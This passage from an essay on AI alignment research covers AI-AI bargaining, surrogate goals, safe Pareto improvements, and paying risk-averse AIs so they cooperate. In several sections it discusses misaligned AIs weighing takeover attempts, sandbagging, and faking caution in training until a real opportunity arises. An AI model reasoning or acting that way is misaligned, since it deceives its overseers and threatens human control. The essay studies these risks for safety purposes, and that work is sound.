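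Negotiation also depends on what an AI expects of its rival. In the earlier contest over 100 units, A could attack now for an average of 48 units or accept B's promise of 55. Suppose that A would end up with only 16 if B broke the promise after growing stronger. If q is A's estimate of the chance that B will keep its word, A prefers the deal when

55q + 16(1 − q) > 48,

which means that q must exceed about 0.82. An AI that has read mostly about treachery might put q at 0.7 and attack, even if it fully intends to keep its own promises. Documents that raised its estimate to 0.9 would prevent the war.

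The documents would help A only if they were accurate. If rivals in B's position really kept their promises 60% of the time, accepting the deal would be worth 39.4 units on average, and A would lose by trusting them. A's developer would then have a reason to remove the documents. The documents would be safest if many developers trained their models to keep promises and the documents described this. An early adopter could still use documents that changed only its own model's conduct, such as examples of an AI keeping a promise it would gain by breaking, but rivals would need a way to tell that the training had worked.

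Researchers could probably afford to test this directly. They could add documents about settlements between AIs to one model's training data and documents about betrayal to that of another copy, then have both bargain in a game where power shifts over time. They would need to measure both how often the models keep their promises and how much they trust others, because one could change without the other.

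### Why reasoning models may cooperate less

Many recent models are trained specifically to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, and Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that such models can cooperate less than models without this training. The reasoning models tended to choose what was rational for the individual but harmful to the group. These results count against the hope that more intelligent agents will see the benefits of cooperation without help.

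Liu and colleagues found a similar effect within single models. When they told agents to decide without writing any reasoning, a long history generally harmed cooperation less. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated without written reasoning and cooperated 7% of the time with it. This gap is an extreme case because the researchers selected the game with the largest difference for each model. They argue that written reasoning lets the model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

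But their fine-tuned Mistral still reasoned before each choice and cooperated almost every time, as did several of the models that coped well with long histories. So the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than the amount, as it did when prompts asked war-gaming models to reflect. In a repeated game, an agent that thinks only about the current round will defect, while one that considers the remaining rounds has a good reason to cooperate. Longer reasoning might make the second agent more cooperative by as much as it makes the first less so.

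Forward-looking reasoning supports cooperation much less when a pre-emptive strike could eliminate the rival, because no later rounds would follow. A disposition to cooperate that rests on expected future gains might disappear when developers most need it, while one that rests on caring about the other side or refusing to betray it could survive. None of the games in *The Memory Curse* let one player eliminate another.

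### Does the disposition survive later training?

Developers usually train a finished model further to teach it new skills, and a company that deploys it may fine-tune it again for its own purposes. The post-training results in *Alignment Pretraining* give some evidence about how further training affects alignment. Misaligned answers rose from 9% to 13% in the model that had read about aligned AIs throughout its training, and from 1% to 15% in the model that had read about them only at the end. Both rates remained well below the 35% for the model trained on ordinary text, but late training lost much of its apparent benefit. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch between their documents and the post-training data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests from users.

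They also found that the effect survived further training on harmless material. But training on text about aligned AIs did not prevent a known failure in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as an unsafe way of doing a task, starts to misbehave much more widely. They did not test the reinforcement learning that companies use to produce reasoning models, which is an important omission because reasoning models may cooperate less.

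Training that rewards an agent for its own gains seems a greater threat to cooperation. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, several models started out fairly cooperative but lost this tendency after ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. A company that trained a purchasing agent to maximise its profit in simulated deals could unintentionally cause the same change. Tennant and colleagues trained a selfish agent to behave morally, which also suggests that such strategies are fairly easy to change. The Advantage Alignment agents that Piche and colleagues tested resisted exploitation by selfish learners, but their weights were fixed during the tests, so this does not show that they would resist retraining.

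Removing the disposition deliberately would be even easier. The fine-tuned Mistral and the Advantage Alignment agents both got their behaviour from an adapter, which anyone with access to the weights could detach to recover the original model. Developers can merge an adapter into the main weights, but an owner who wants a more aggressive agent could then fine-tune the merged model again. Training therefore protects against forgetfulness better than a prompt does, but it offers little more protection against an owner who gains by removing the disposition.

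### Unfamiliar partners

An agent that cooperates with copies of itself may fail to cooperate with an unfamiliar agent that has different habits and vocabulary. Of the language model experiments described here, those by Piche and colleagues give the best evidence on this, because they tested agents against greedy, cooperative and learning partners. But all the agents they trained for these pairings came from the same Qwen model, and when Advantage Alignment agents faced each other, each played only a copy from its own training run.

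Separate training runs may teach different conventions. One agent might treat a claim of 6 coins out of 10 as a reasonable opening, while another might treat it as a betrayal that calls for punishment. Both would be reciprocating by their own standards, but they could still fall into the kind of mutual retaliation that a long memory prolongs. AIs from rival companies would differ even more. Researchers could test this cheaply by pairing agents from separate runs, and then from different model families, before anyone relies on the training to prevent conflict.

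## Surrogate goals that make carried-out threats harmless

Even a well-trained agent may meet a rival that makes threats, and some of those threats will fail. If the rival then carries them out, both sides end up worse off. A surrogate goal limits this damage by making the agent respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one, so a rival can do equally well with the harmless one.

Suppose Bob has put an AI agent in charge of an asset worth 60 to him. Alice demands the asset and threatens to spend 10 on a campaign that would harm Bob by 100. Bob's agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses. On average, Bob loses

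0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72.

The agent can have good reason to refuse sometimes, because it cannot be sure that Alice isn't bluffing, and always giving in would attract more threats.

Now suppose Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning 10 of her own money as about her spending 10 on the campaign. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 70% of the time, but when it refuses, Alice burns the money, which doesn't harm Bob. His average loss falls to 0.7 × 60 = 42. Alice gets the asset and loses the 10 as often as before, so she is no worse off.

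Bob gains only in the 30% of cases in which the threat fails. He still loses the asset as often as before, so a surrogate goal does not protect him from extortion. But it needs no agreement with Alice, who only has to know about it, and Bob has a selfish reason to adopt it. Few other low-cost measures have both advantages.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

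### Improvements that do not depend on who would have won

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to a threat with probability p, and Bob loses 60 if it gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out. His expected loss is 60p + 100(1 − p) without the surrogate goal and 60p with it, because a carried-out threat no longer harms him. The difference, 100(1 − p), is never negative, so neither Bob nor Alice needs to know p to tell that the surrogate goal leaves him no worse off.

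This works only if Alice believes that the agent treats the two threats alike. Otherwise, she will threaten something she knows Bob values. Burning the money must also cost her no more than the campaign would, and the agent must give in as often as before. If it gave in less often to the harmless threat, Alice would go back to the harmful one, and if it gave in more often, she would have a reason to make more threats.

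*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares surrogate goals with two other ways Bob could deal with threats, each of which has a problem that surrogate goals avoid. Bob could commit his agent never to give in, but that would harm Alice, so she might resist it. He could also pay Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, but he would first have to work out how the dispute would otherwise end.

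The second advantage is especially useful when the parties disagree about who would have won. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each an average of 3. But a player who expects to get 5 will refuse the toss, and if both expect to get 5, they cannot agree on any particular outcome.

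Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest replacing the original game with a "token game". Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding agreement determines what they will actually do and pay each other for each pair of answers. The table gives the payoffs of the first and second player.

| First player | Second player | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
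| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should make the same choices, but no outcome is worse for either of them. A player gains from the change unless they are certain of winning 5, in which case it makes no difference.

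The extra payoffs come from an action the second player would never normally choose: conceding completely, which gives the second player 0 and the first player 8. The two can then share the 8. If both write "dare", the agreement has them draw lots between really daring and both swerving, which makes a clash less likely but still possible.

Other safe Pareto improvements replace the conflict itself. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes agents that bargain as they otherwise would but, if negotiation fails, simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. In the earlier contest over 100 units, where war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, this would give them averages of 60 and 40, because nothing would be destroyed. They would not have to agree on a fair split, but they would need a simulation that both trusted.

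The parties would also need some way to hold the loser to the result. If they had one, they could solve a commitment problem directly. Safe Pareto improvements therefore seem to add the most where more credible promises would not help, such as when both sides have already bound themselves to incompatible demands.

### Building a surrogate goal into a language model

Oesterheld and his co-authors ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They tested whether a model could learn to give in to harmless threats as often as to harmful ones without changing its behaviour in other situations.

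They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and checked each one by hand twice, correcting most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells the owner of a small restaurant to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener would waste the money on something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas. A model with a surrogate goal should still ignore this threat.

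The models' normal behaviour made this hard to test. Some seemed never to give in, and a model that never gives in trivially treats both threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt with examples of threats to take seriously and threats to ignore. The rates of giving in partly reflect this prompt, so they are poor evidence of how the models would respond to extortion without it.

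Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- The simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat the burning of $1,000 exactly like $1,000 spent on harming its user.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with responses that a model had given to the matching ordinary threats. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing.
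- The three-step method used scaffolding to call the model up to three times. The first call checked for a surrogate threat. If there was one, the second call rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and the third responded to the rewritten scenario.
- A variant of the three-step method used a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Each call in the three-step method started with a fresh context, so the model making the decision never saw the surrogate threat or any mention of surrogate goals. A model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in, and an explanation of the theory might make it reason more like a game theorist. If the first two steps work correctly, the third treats both kinds of threat the same way.

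The researchers sampled 20 responses to each version of a scenario and measured the error as the average over scenarios of

(p_surrogate − p_ordinary)²,

where p_ordinary is the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat, and p_surrogate is the modified model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat. If these are 70% and 60%, the squared difference is 0.01.

Two identical probabilities, each estimated from only 20 responses, can look different by chance. For a model that always had a 50% chance of giving in, random variation alone would produce an average squared difference of 0.025, the same as a real gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so the corrected figure can be slightly negative when the real difference is close to zero.

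### How well each method worked

Fine-tuning matched the two rates most closely, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, while the simple prompt changed them considerably.

With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused so many requests to rewrite a threat that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 was also the only model they fine-tuned. The small difference between fine-tuning and the ordinary three-step method is therefore weak evidence that either is more accurate.

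Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on responses from the more capable GPT-4. The aim was to preserve GPT-3.5's own way of responding to threats, and training on GPT-4's responses might have changed it.

The researchers also worried that a model might start protecting money from fire when nobody had made a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. They tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn, 950 by accident and 266 on purpose. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would try to save the money.

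| Method | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning combined with the simple prompt | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 points |

The simple prompt also had the least consistent effect on general ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it became much less willing to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on test scores.

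Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method, and its limited side effects are a good reason to do so. It needs only two calls to the model for an ordinary request, instead of one, and three for a surrogate threat. An owner could try it without access to the model's weights.

But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Later systems may follow the simple prompt more accurately, in which case the scaffolding would add less. They may also be less likely to recommend giving in to a criminal, or to write the threat that the second step requires. The advantage of separate contexts should carry over better than the exact scores, because it comes from the text the model is given when it decides.

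The experiment also had no threatener choosing between the harmful and the harmless threat, because each model only responded to a written scenario. The results show that a developer can make an agent respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but they don't show that rivals would switch to the harmless kind. A more direct test, which the researchers suggest, would measure how much other agents can extract with each kind.

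### Threats without a harmless counterpart

The models could only give in or refuse, but a real target has more options. If Alice threatens Bob with negative advertisements, he can prepare advertisements of his own. He has no comparable response to a threat to burn money, so it is unclear what his agent should do. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a surrogate goal hard to build and evaluate.

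Third parties cause a similar problem. Suppose Alice threatens to block a port that Bob shares with Carol. Carol might help Bob resist or press him to give in, but she has no reason to get involved if Alice threatens to burn money instead. The surrogate threat therefore changes Bob's bargaining position, even if it costs Alice the same.

A surrogate goal also relies on Alice gaining nothing from harming Bob except pressure on him. If the campaign also brought her new customers worth 8, its net cost to her would be only 2, and she would not burn 10 instead. For the same reason, surrogate goals offer little protection against a pre-emptive strike. An AI that attacks a growing rival wants to weaken the rival, and burning its own resources would not achieve that. Shifts in power looked like the most serious cause of conflict between AI systems, and surrogate goals do little to address them.

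Safe Pareto improvements guarantee only that the parties to the bargain are no worse off. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They agree that if the talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without using such a device. People would presumably also prefer a takeover attempt to the doomsday device, but they would still face two AIs trying to seize control. In other cases, an agreement that spares both AIs could leave people worse off than the conflict it replaced.

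### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

Alice may not know about Bob's surrogate goal, or may not believe that he has it. She may also have private reasons to prefer the original threat. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann considers this last possibility one of the two main obstacles.

Suppose Alice secretly owns a newspaper, so a campaign that Bob thinks would cost her 10 would cost only 6. Burning 10 would then be a worse deal for her than running the campaign. Bob could make the harmless threat more attractive to her by having his agent treat a threat to burn 5 like a threat to run a campaign that costs 10. But this would also make threats cheaper for everybody else. If the agent refuses 30% of the time, a threat that costs 10 to carry out is worth making only if the asset is worth more than about 4.3 to the threatener, compared with about 2.1 for a threat that costs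 5. Bob would suffer less from each failed threat but would probably receive more threats.

DiGiovanni recommends a smaller discount of this kind. Bob's agent might treat a threat to burn 9 like a harmful threat that costs 10, which would compensate Alice for the risk that the agent does not really care about burnt money. A small discount is enough when both sides know the costs, and it gives Alice only a slight reason to demand more. But it would not attract the secret newspaper owner, so Bob has to guess how much private information his rivals have.

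Bob could instead have his agent refuse harmful threats more often. This gives a well-informed rival a clear reason to switch to harmless threats, but it is dangerous if the rival is not paying attention. If the agent gave in to only 50% of harmful threats and Alice kept making them anyway, Bob would lose an average of 80 instead of 72. Partly because of this risk, Oesterheld and colleagues chose to have the agent give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

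Alice might also make both threats at once to put more pressure on Bob. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 post suggests a surrogate goal may be safer if it can grow without limit than if it is either met or not. Burning money fits, since Alice can always threaten to burn more. The post also warns against surrogates that overlap with the original goal. If a person who fears death adopts "prevent murder" as a surrogate goal, a single death threat targets both goals.

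The other obstacle Baumann describes is that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with keeping it from affecting the agent's other behaviour. Rivals learn what an agent cares about mostly by watching what it does. An agent that really hated to see money burn would presumably spend resources to prevent it, but Bob does not want his agent to waste resources on that. In the 1,216 side-effect scenarios, a method scores worse if it makes the agent do so. The best method in the experiment therefore produces an agent that gives outsiders almost no sign of having a surrogate goal.

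Baumann's preferred answer is to build AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect. Bob could publish the code for the three-step method, though Alice would still need proof that his agent was running it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards, such as a promise never to take a certain action. If the agent takes that action even once, it has clearly broken the promise. A promise to give in 70% of the time is harder to check, because a single refusal is consistent with it.

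### The temptation to bargain harder

When Alice threatens to burn money instead of doing real harm, Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses. If he secretly told it to refuse every threat, his loss would fall from 42 to 0 for as long as Alice kept making the harmless threat. When she noticed, she would go back to threatening the campaign. If the agent still refused, Bob would lose 100 every time, more than the 72 he lost before anybody had a surrogate goal.

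This is the most serious objection to the method, because it can apply even if Bob's agent treats both kinds of threat exactly alike. Alice may be able to verify that it does. But she also needs to know that Bob was not led to choose a tougher agent by expecting the surrogate goal to protect him, and it is hard to see how he could prove that.

Owners could shift towards tougher agents without intending to. Suppose many owners use surrogate goals, and threateners cannot tell a tough agent, which never gives in, from an ordinary one. If s is the share of threats that are harmless, a tough agent costs its owner an average of 100(1 − s) per threat, while an ordinary agent costs 42s + 72(1 − s). The tough agent costs less when s exceeds 0.4. Owners who keep the agents that lose them the least money would then gradually end up with tough ones. Threateners would eventually find that burning money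 no longer worked, and some would go back to causing real harm.

Simulated wars create the same temptation. If A and B can fall back on a simulation that destroys nothing, A should hold out for 60 units instead of 48, and B for 40 instead of 32. These higher demands do no harm if both sides use the simulation, but they could start a real war if a rival does not.

DiGiovanni sets out two standards an agent could meet to reassure its rivals. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that no safe Pareto improvement was available, meets the first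 standard and fails the second. The first is easier to meet, and DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether rivals would insist on the second.

One reply is that Bob should give his agent the surrogate goal before it decides how to bargain. The decisions then come from an agent that really cares about money being burned, so it has no more reason to be reckless than it had before. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry about the opposite order, in which a person who plans to use surrogate goals in 20 years makes many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the AI systems.

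This reply works best when a single agent makes every later decision, and is less convincing for a company that keeps retraining its agents and rewriting their prompts. In the three-step method, no part of the system has the goal of avoiding burnt money, because the last call receives only an ordinary threat. The owner controls the prompt for that call and loses nothing when the call returns a refusal, so the owner still has a reason to write a tougher prompt.

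### What could stop agents from adopting it

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doubts this is certain enough for developers to leave the subject to them, given how much a conflict could destroy. His agenda concentrates on early decisions, by people or less capable AIs, that could later rule out these agreements by removing an agent's incentive or ability to take part.

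An agent may have good reasons to refuse an agreement even if everyone would gain from taking part. It may fear that a rival will accept the agreement and then demand more, or that the rival will refuse and demand more because it knows the agent is willing to compromise. The two may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem in another form.

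In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and his colleagues found conditions that remove all three worries. In their scheme, called renegotiation, each agent makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, the agents propose outcomes that both prefer to conflict, and they accept one if their proposals match. Under the right conditions, each agent does at least as well as if it had given in completely to the other. If A demanded 50 of the 100 units and B demanded 80, A would get at least 20 and B at least 50.

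The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit at the same time, and each must be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. They must also expect that a rival who stays out will not bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni thinks simultaneous commitment may be unnecessary. He also reports that one of the published procedures is flawed because it offers a fallback outcome even to rivals who bargain more aggressively, but he expects that making the offer conditional would fix this.

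Oesterheld has raised a further difficulty, which the agenda calls a gap in the justification. A surrogate goal improves on Bob's old way of responding to threats, but he could instead commit his agent never to give in. If Alice believed this before deciding what to do, she would have no reason to threaten him and he would lose nothing. If she had already committed herself to the threat, he would lose 100. A proof that the surrogate goal is better than the old policy therefore doesn't establish that Bob should prefer it to this gamble. One response is to look for improvements that work from any starting strategy, including never giving in, and renegotiation is an attempt at this.

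Early rules could also stop an AI from using a surrogate goal. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had already killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to avoid further harm. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any people, and he thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

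That seems too optimistic. A misaligned AI could describe some other change as a surrogate goal, or make sure nobody was available to ask. Elsewhere in the agenda, DiGiovanni points out that an agent can change how it responds to threats without changing its preferences more broadly. Allowing only that change would preserve most of the benefit and be much harder to abuse.

The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or overlook such improvements when they would clearly help. It also wants to know whether good explanatory material in the prompt or training data improves the models' behaviour. DiGiovanni's impression so far is that current models reason poorly about the subject even when given a lot of background information. He acknowledges that results from current models may not carry over to later ones, and that interventions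 could have harmful side effects. For now, he asks AI companies only to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where doing so takes little effort.

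## Risk-averse AIs that accept small payments

Surrogate goals give little protection against an AI that attacks to gain resources. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill address this motive in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), where they propose that developers train AIs to be risk-averse in resources and pay them modest sums for their work. Such an AI values each further unit of money or computing power less than the one before, so it would rather have $40 for certain than a 50% chance of $100. The proposal is meant to keep peace between AIs and people, but risk aversion would also affect disputes between AIs.

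Suppose a misaligned AI secretly wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by attempting a takeover. A salary that it could spend on paperclips would give it something to lose. But if the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and has a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe, it will turn down any offer of less than half the universe. People could hardly afford to pay that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe that they would pay it.

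### The price of cooperation

Forethought recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Utility rises from 0 towards 1 but never exceeds it. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63 and $500 is worth 0.99, so the rest of the universe adds almost nothing to the first few hundred dollars.

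Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and ends up with nothing if it fails. Success is worth almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 1/51, so

x > 100 ln 51 ≈ $393.

Forethought gives the figure as about $394, which is what a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth to an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year.

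More generally, if p is the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay and q is its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed, the payment must exceed

(1/α) ln[p / (p − q)].

If p is 90% and q is 50%, a payment of $81 would be enough. If p is instead 50.1%, the payment would still only need to be about $622. But if q is as high as p, no payment is large enough.

The AI's existing wealth does not appear in the formula, so the AI makes the same choices whether it has $1 or $1 million. It does not take bigger risks as its savings grow. Most other kinds of risk aversion lack this property.

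Copies of the AI may not care about each other's income, so Forethought recommends paying every running copy. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost $100,000 a day. For an AI that writes 100 tokens a second, that wage is about 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. Forethought also suggests paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI. Paying a hundred times as much looks affordable, but paying a thousand times as much would use up the entire price.

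### Too little risk aversion, and too much

Developers are unlikely to hit α = 0.01 exactly. If α were 0.000001, the same calculation would give

x > 1,000,000 ln 51 ≈ $3.93 million,

or about $1,000 a day. This AI would seem almost indifferent to risk in everyday decisions. It would value $1,000 for certain about as much as a 50% chance of $2,001. Forethought argues that the wage could still be affordable, because a day of superintelligent labour would be worth far more. But a million copies would cost $1 billion a day. Developers could defer much of the payment, or pay once for the AI to reveal its misalignment and then run fewer copies.

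An AI that is too risk-averse will prefer a small, safe theft to a larger but less certain payment for cooperating. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If its risk aversion is α = 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft only 0.09. At α = 0.1, theft rises to 0.63 and cooperation to only 0.51, so the AI steals. Setting α ten times too high therefore leads to theft, whereas an AI with α set 10,000 times too low is expensive to pay but still manageable, so developers should err towards too little risk aversion.

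### Getting useful work from a cautious AI

An owner may want an AI to take sensible risks with the owner's money. Forethought compares the AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but takes risks with the fund's money because the bonus scheme rewards it. Developers could similarly design an AI's pay so that the AI takes as much risk with the owner's resources as the owner wants.

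Training an AI to be risk-averse could also make it more cautious in the work it does for its owner. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made them more risk-averse. This caution persisted when prompts pushed against it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts.

Payment could also discourage sandbagging, or deliberately doing a task badly. If an honest piece of safety research would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while an AI with α = 0.01 would want about $2. If nobody could judge the research for five years, developers could promise to pay later. In the earlier case, where the AI has a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, the $393 payment would grow to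 about $633.

### When no payment is enough

An AI that is 99% sure of winning will cooperate only if it is more than 99% sure that people will pay. Forethought accepts that payments may fail with extremely powerful AIs. It hopes to make deals with weaker AIs first, including the same AIs earlier in their training, when they might still suspect that an apparent opportunity for takeover is a test. These AIs could reveal their real goals or help align their successors. The method is therefore useful only for a limited time, and its long-term value depends on what people do with the help they buy.

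The AI also has to trust the offer. Developers control almost everything it sees, and researchers often make fake offers to test models. An AI might expect society to change so much that nobody honours an old promise. Forethought mainly proposes that developers actually pay AIs, starting in training, and build a public record of doing so. Companies could reserve a communication channel for genuine offers or appoint a team to pay AIs. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and governments could let AIs own property and make contracts.

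An AI is more likely to believe a promise of a few hundred dollars than a promise of half the universe. But a record of paying AIs while people need their help is weaker evidence that people will pay once they no longer need it. This matters most for deferred payments, which Forethought's proposal relies on for research that is hard to evaluate.

### How developers could train risk aversion

Developers could use some familiar methods to make an AI risk-averse. They could describe risk aversion in the document that sets out the AI's intended character, add stories about risk-averse AIs to the training data, or train the AI on hypothetical gambles. They could also use activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

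Forethought also proposes two methods that involve real payments. In one, Resource Lottery Training, the AI might choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Developers reward the choice that fits the target utility function, run the lottery and let the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

The other method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary training. In a simplified version with one decision and no initial wealth, an AI that earns reward r receives a payment P such that

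1 − e^(−αP) = βr,

where β sets the scale of the payments. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, a reward of 0.5 brings $29 and a reward of 1 brings $69. The target utility function values $69 exactly twice as highly as $29, so the behaviour that earns the most reward on average also gives the highest expected utility. The method needs tasks with more than two possible outcomes, because an AI that can only pass or fail has no risks to balance. Developers could fix this by letting the AI bet on its own success.

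Because the method leaves the rewards unchanged, an AI that ignores the payments and pursues reward will do just as well in training as one that has learned the intended attitude to money. Good performance would therefore not show that the AI had become risk-averse in dollars. Resource Lottery Training gives clearer evidence, because it rewards the choice between gambles directly.

Forethought still sees reasons for cautious optimism. Trainers can calculate the right choice between two gambles even if they don't know how much wealth the AI thinks it has, whereas they may struggle to tell whether it followed instructions across millions of lines of code. Many different goals would also be acceptable. An AI that cares about paperclips instead of people may still be safe to employ if the way it values them makes it risk-averse in resources. AIs may also learn risk aversion quickly, since GPT-4o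 learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. An AI that becomes risk-averse before it can deceive its trainers may have no reason to resist the training. But an AI that already has ambitious goals and understands its situation could fake caution until it had a real opportunity.

### Tests from hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical stakes

Developers can afford to train AIs on small gambles, but they need the resulting risk aversion to hold when an AI could gain control of the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Because no economy could pay such sums, they told the models to treat the dollar figures as correspondingly large quantities of resources. For scoring, they labelled the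 safe option as cooperation and the risky one as rebellion.

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of the astronomical gambles. Training it to imitate worked examples raised this to about 70%, training it on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and activation steering to 39%. The effects were similar in models of other sizes and families.

The rise from 2% to 70% is large, but Zhang and colleagues say that the result is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If an AI had a 70% chance of turning down each of ten independent opportunities to rebel, it would turn down all ten less than 3% of the time. Real opportunities would not be independent, and the 70% figure would differ between AIs, but a safeguard against takeover needs a failure rate much lower than 30%.

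Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote 12 short "constitutions" containing the target utility function and first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, the student, answered open-ended questions about topics such as personal finance and charitable grants, and was trained to choose words more like those the teacher would have chosen. The main test used menus of gambles with stated probabilities, which the student had never practised on.

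All four models behaved cautiously when the constitution was in the prompt. The two Gemma students came close to their teachers on the main test, while the two Qwen students improved much less. But when the format changed, for example when the choice was hidden inside a larger task, the best Qwen students chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time. Qwen models trained on worked gambles did so only 46% to 57% of the time. Gemma models trained on gambles did at least as well as the character-trained ones. The Qwen comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of character training, because it uses the best of 12 constitutions.

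Giving the model procedures to follow worked less well on all four models than describing what kind of agent it is. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording, and the Gemma models barely changed over roughly the first two million tokens.

The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question near the point where the target agent would be indifferent, which is the error that could lead to petty theft. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which could raise the price of cooperation. At a discount rate of 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 promised for research in five years would have to rise to almost $3,000. But an AI that cares less about the distant future may also be less interested in a long plan to take over. The models' general ability changed little.

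In both experiments, the models only described what they would do in an imagined situation, so neither tested an AI that had real wealth and a real chance to seize more. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter called the idea better than average but would be surprised if current techniques could keep a superintelligent AI risk-averse. The person who replied admitted being unsure but thought the chances were somewhat higher for less capable AIs, which could then help align their successors.

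### How a cautious AI could still be dangerous

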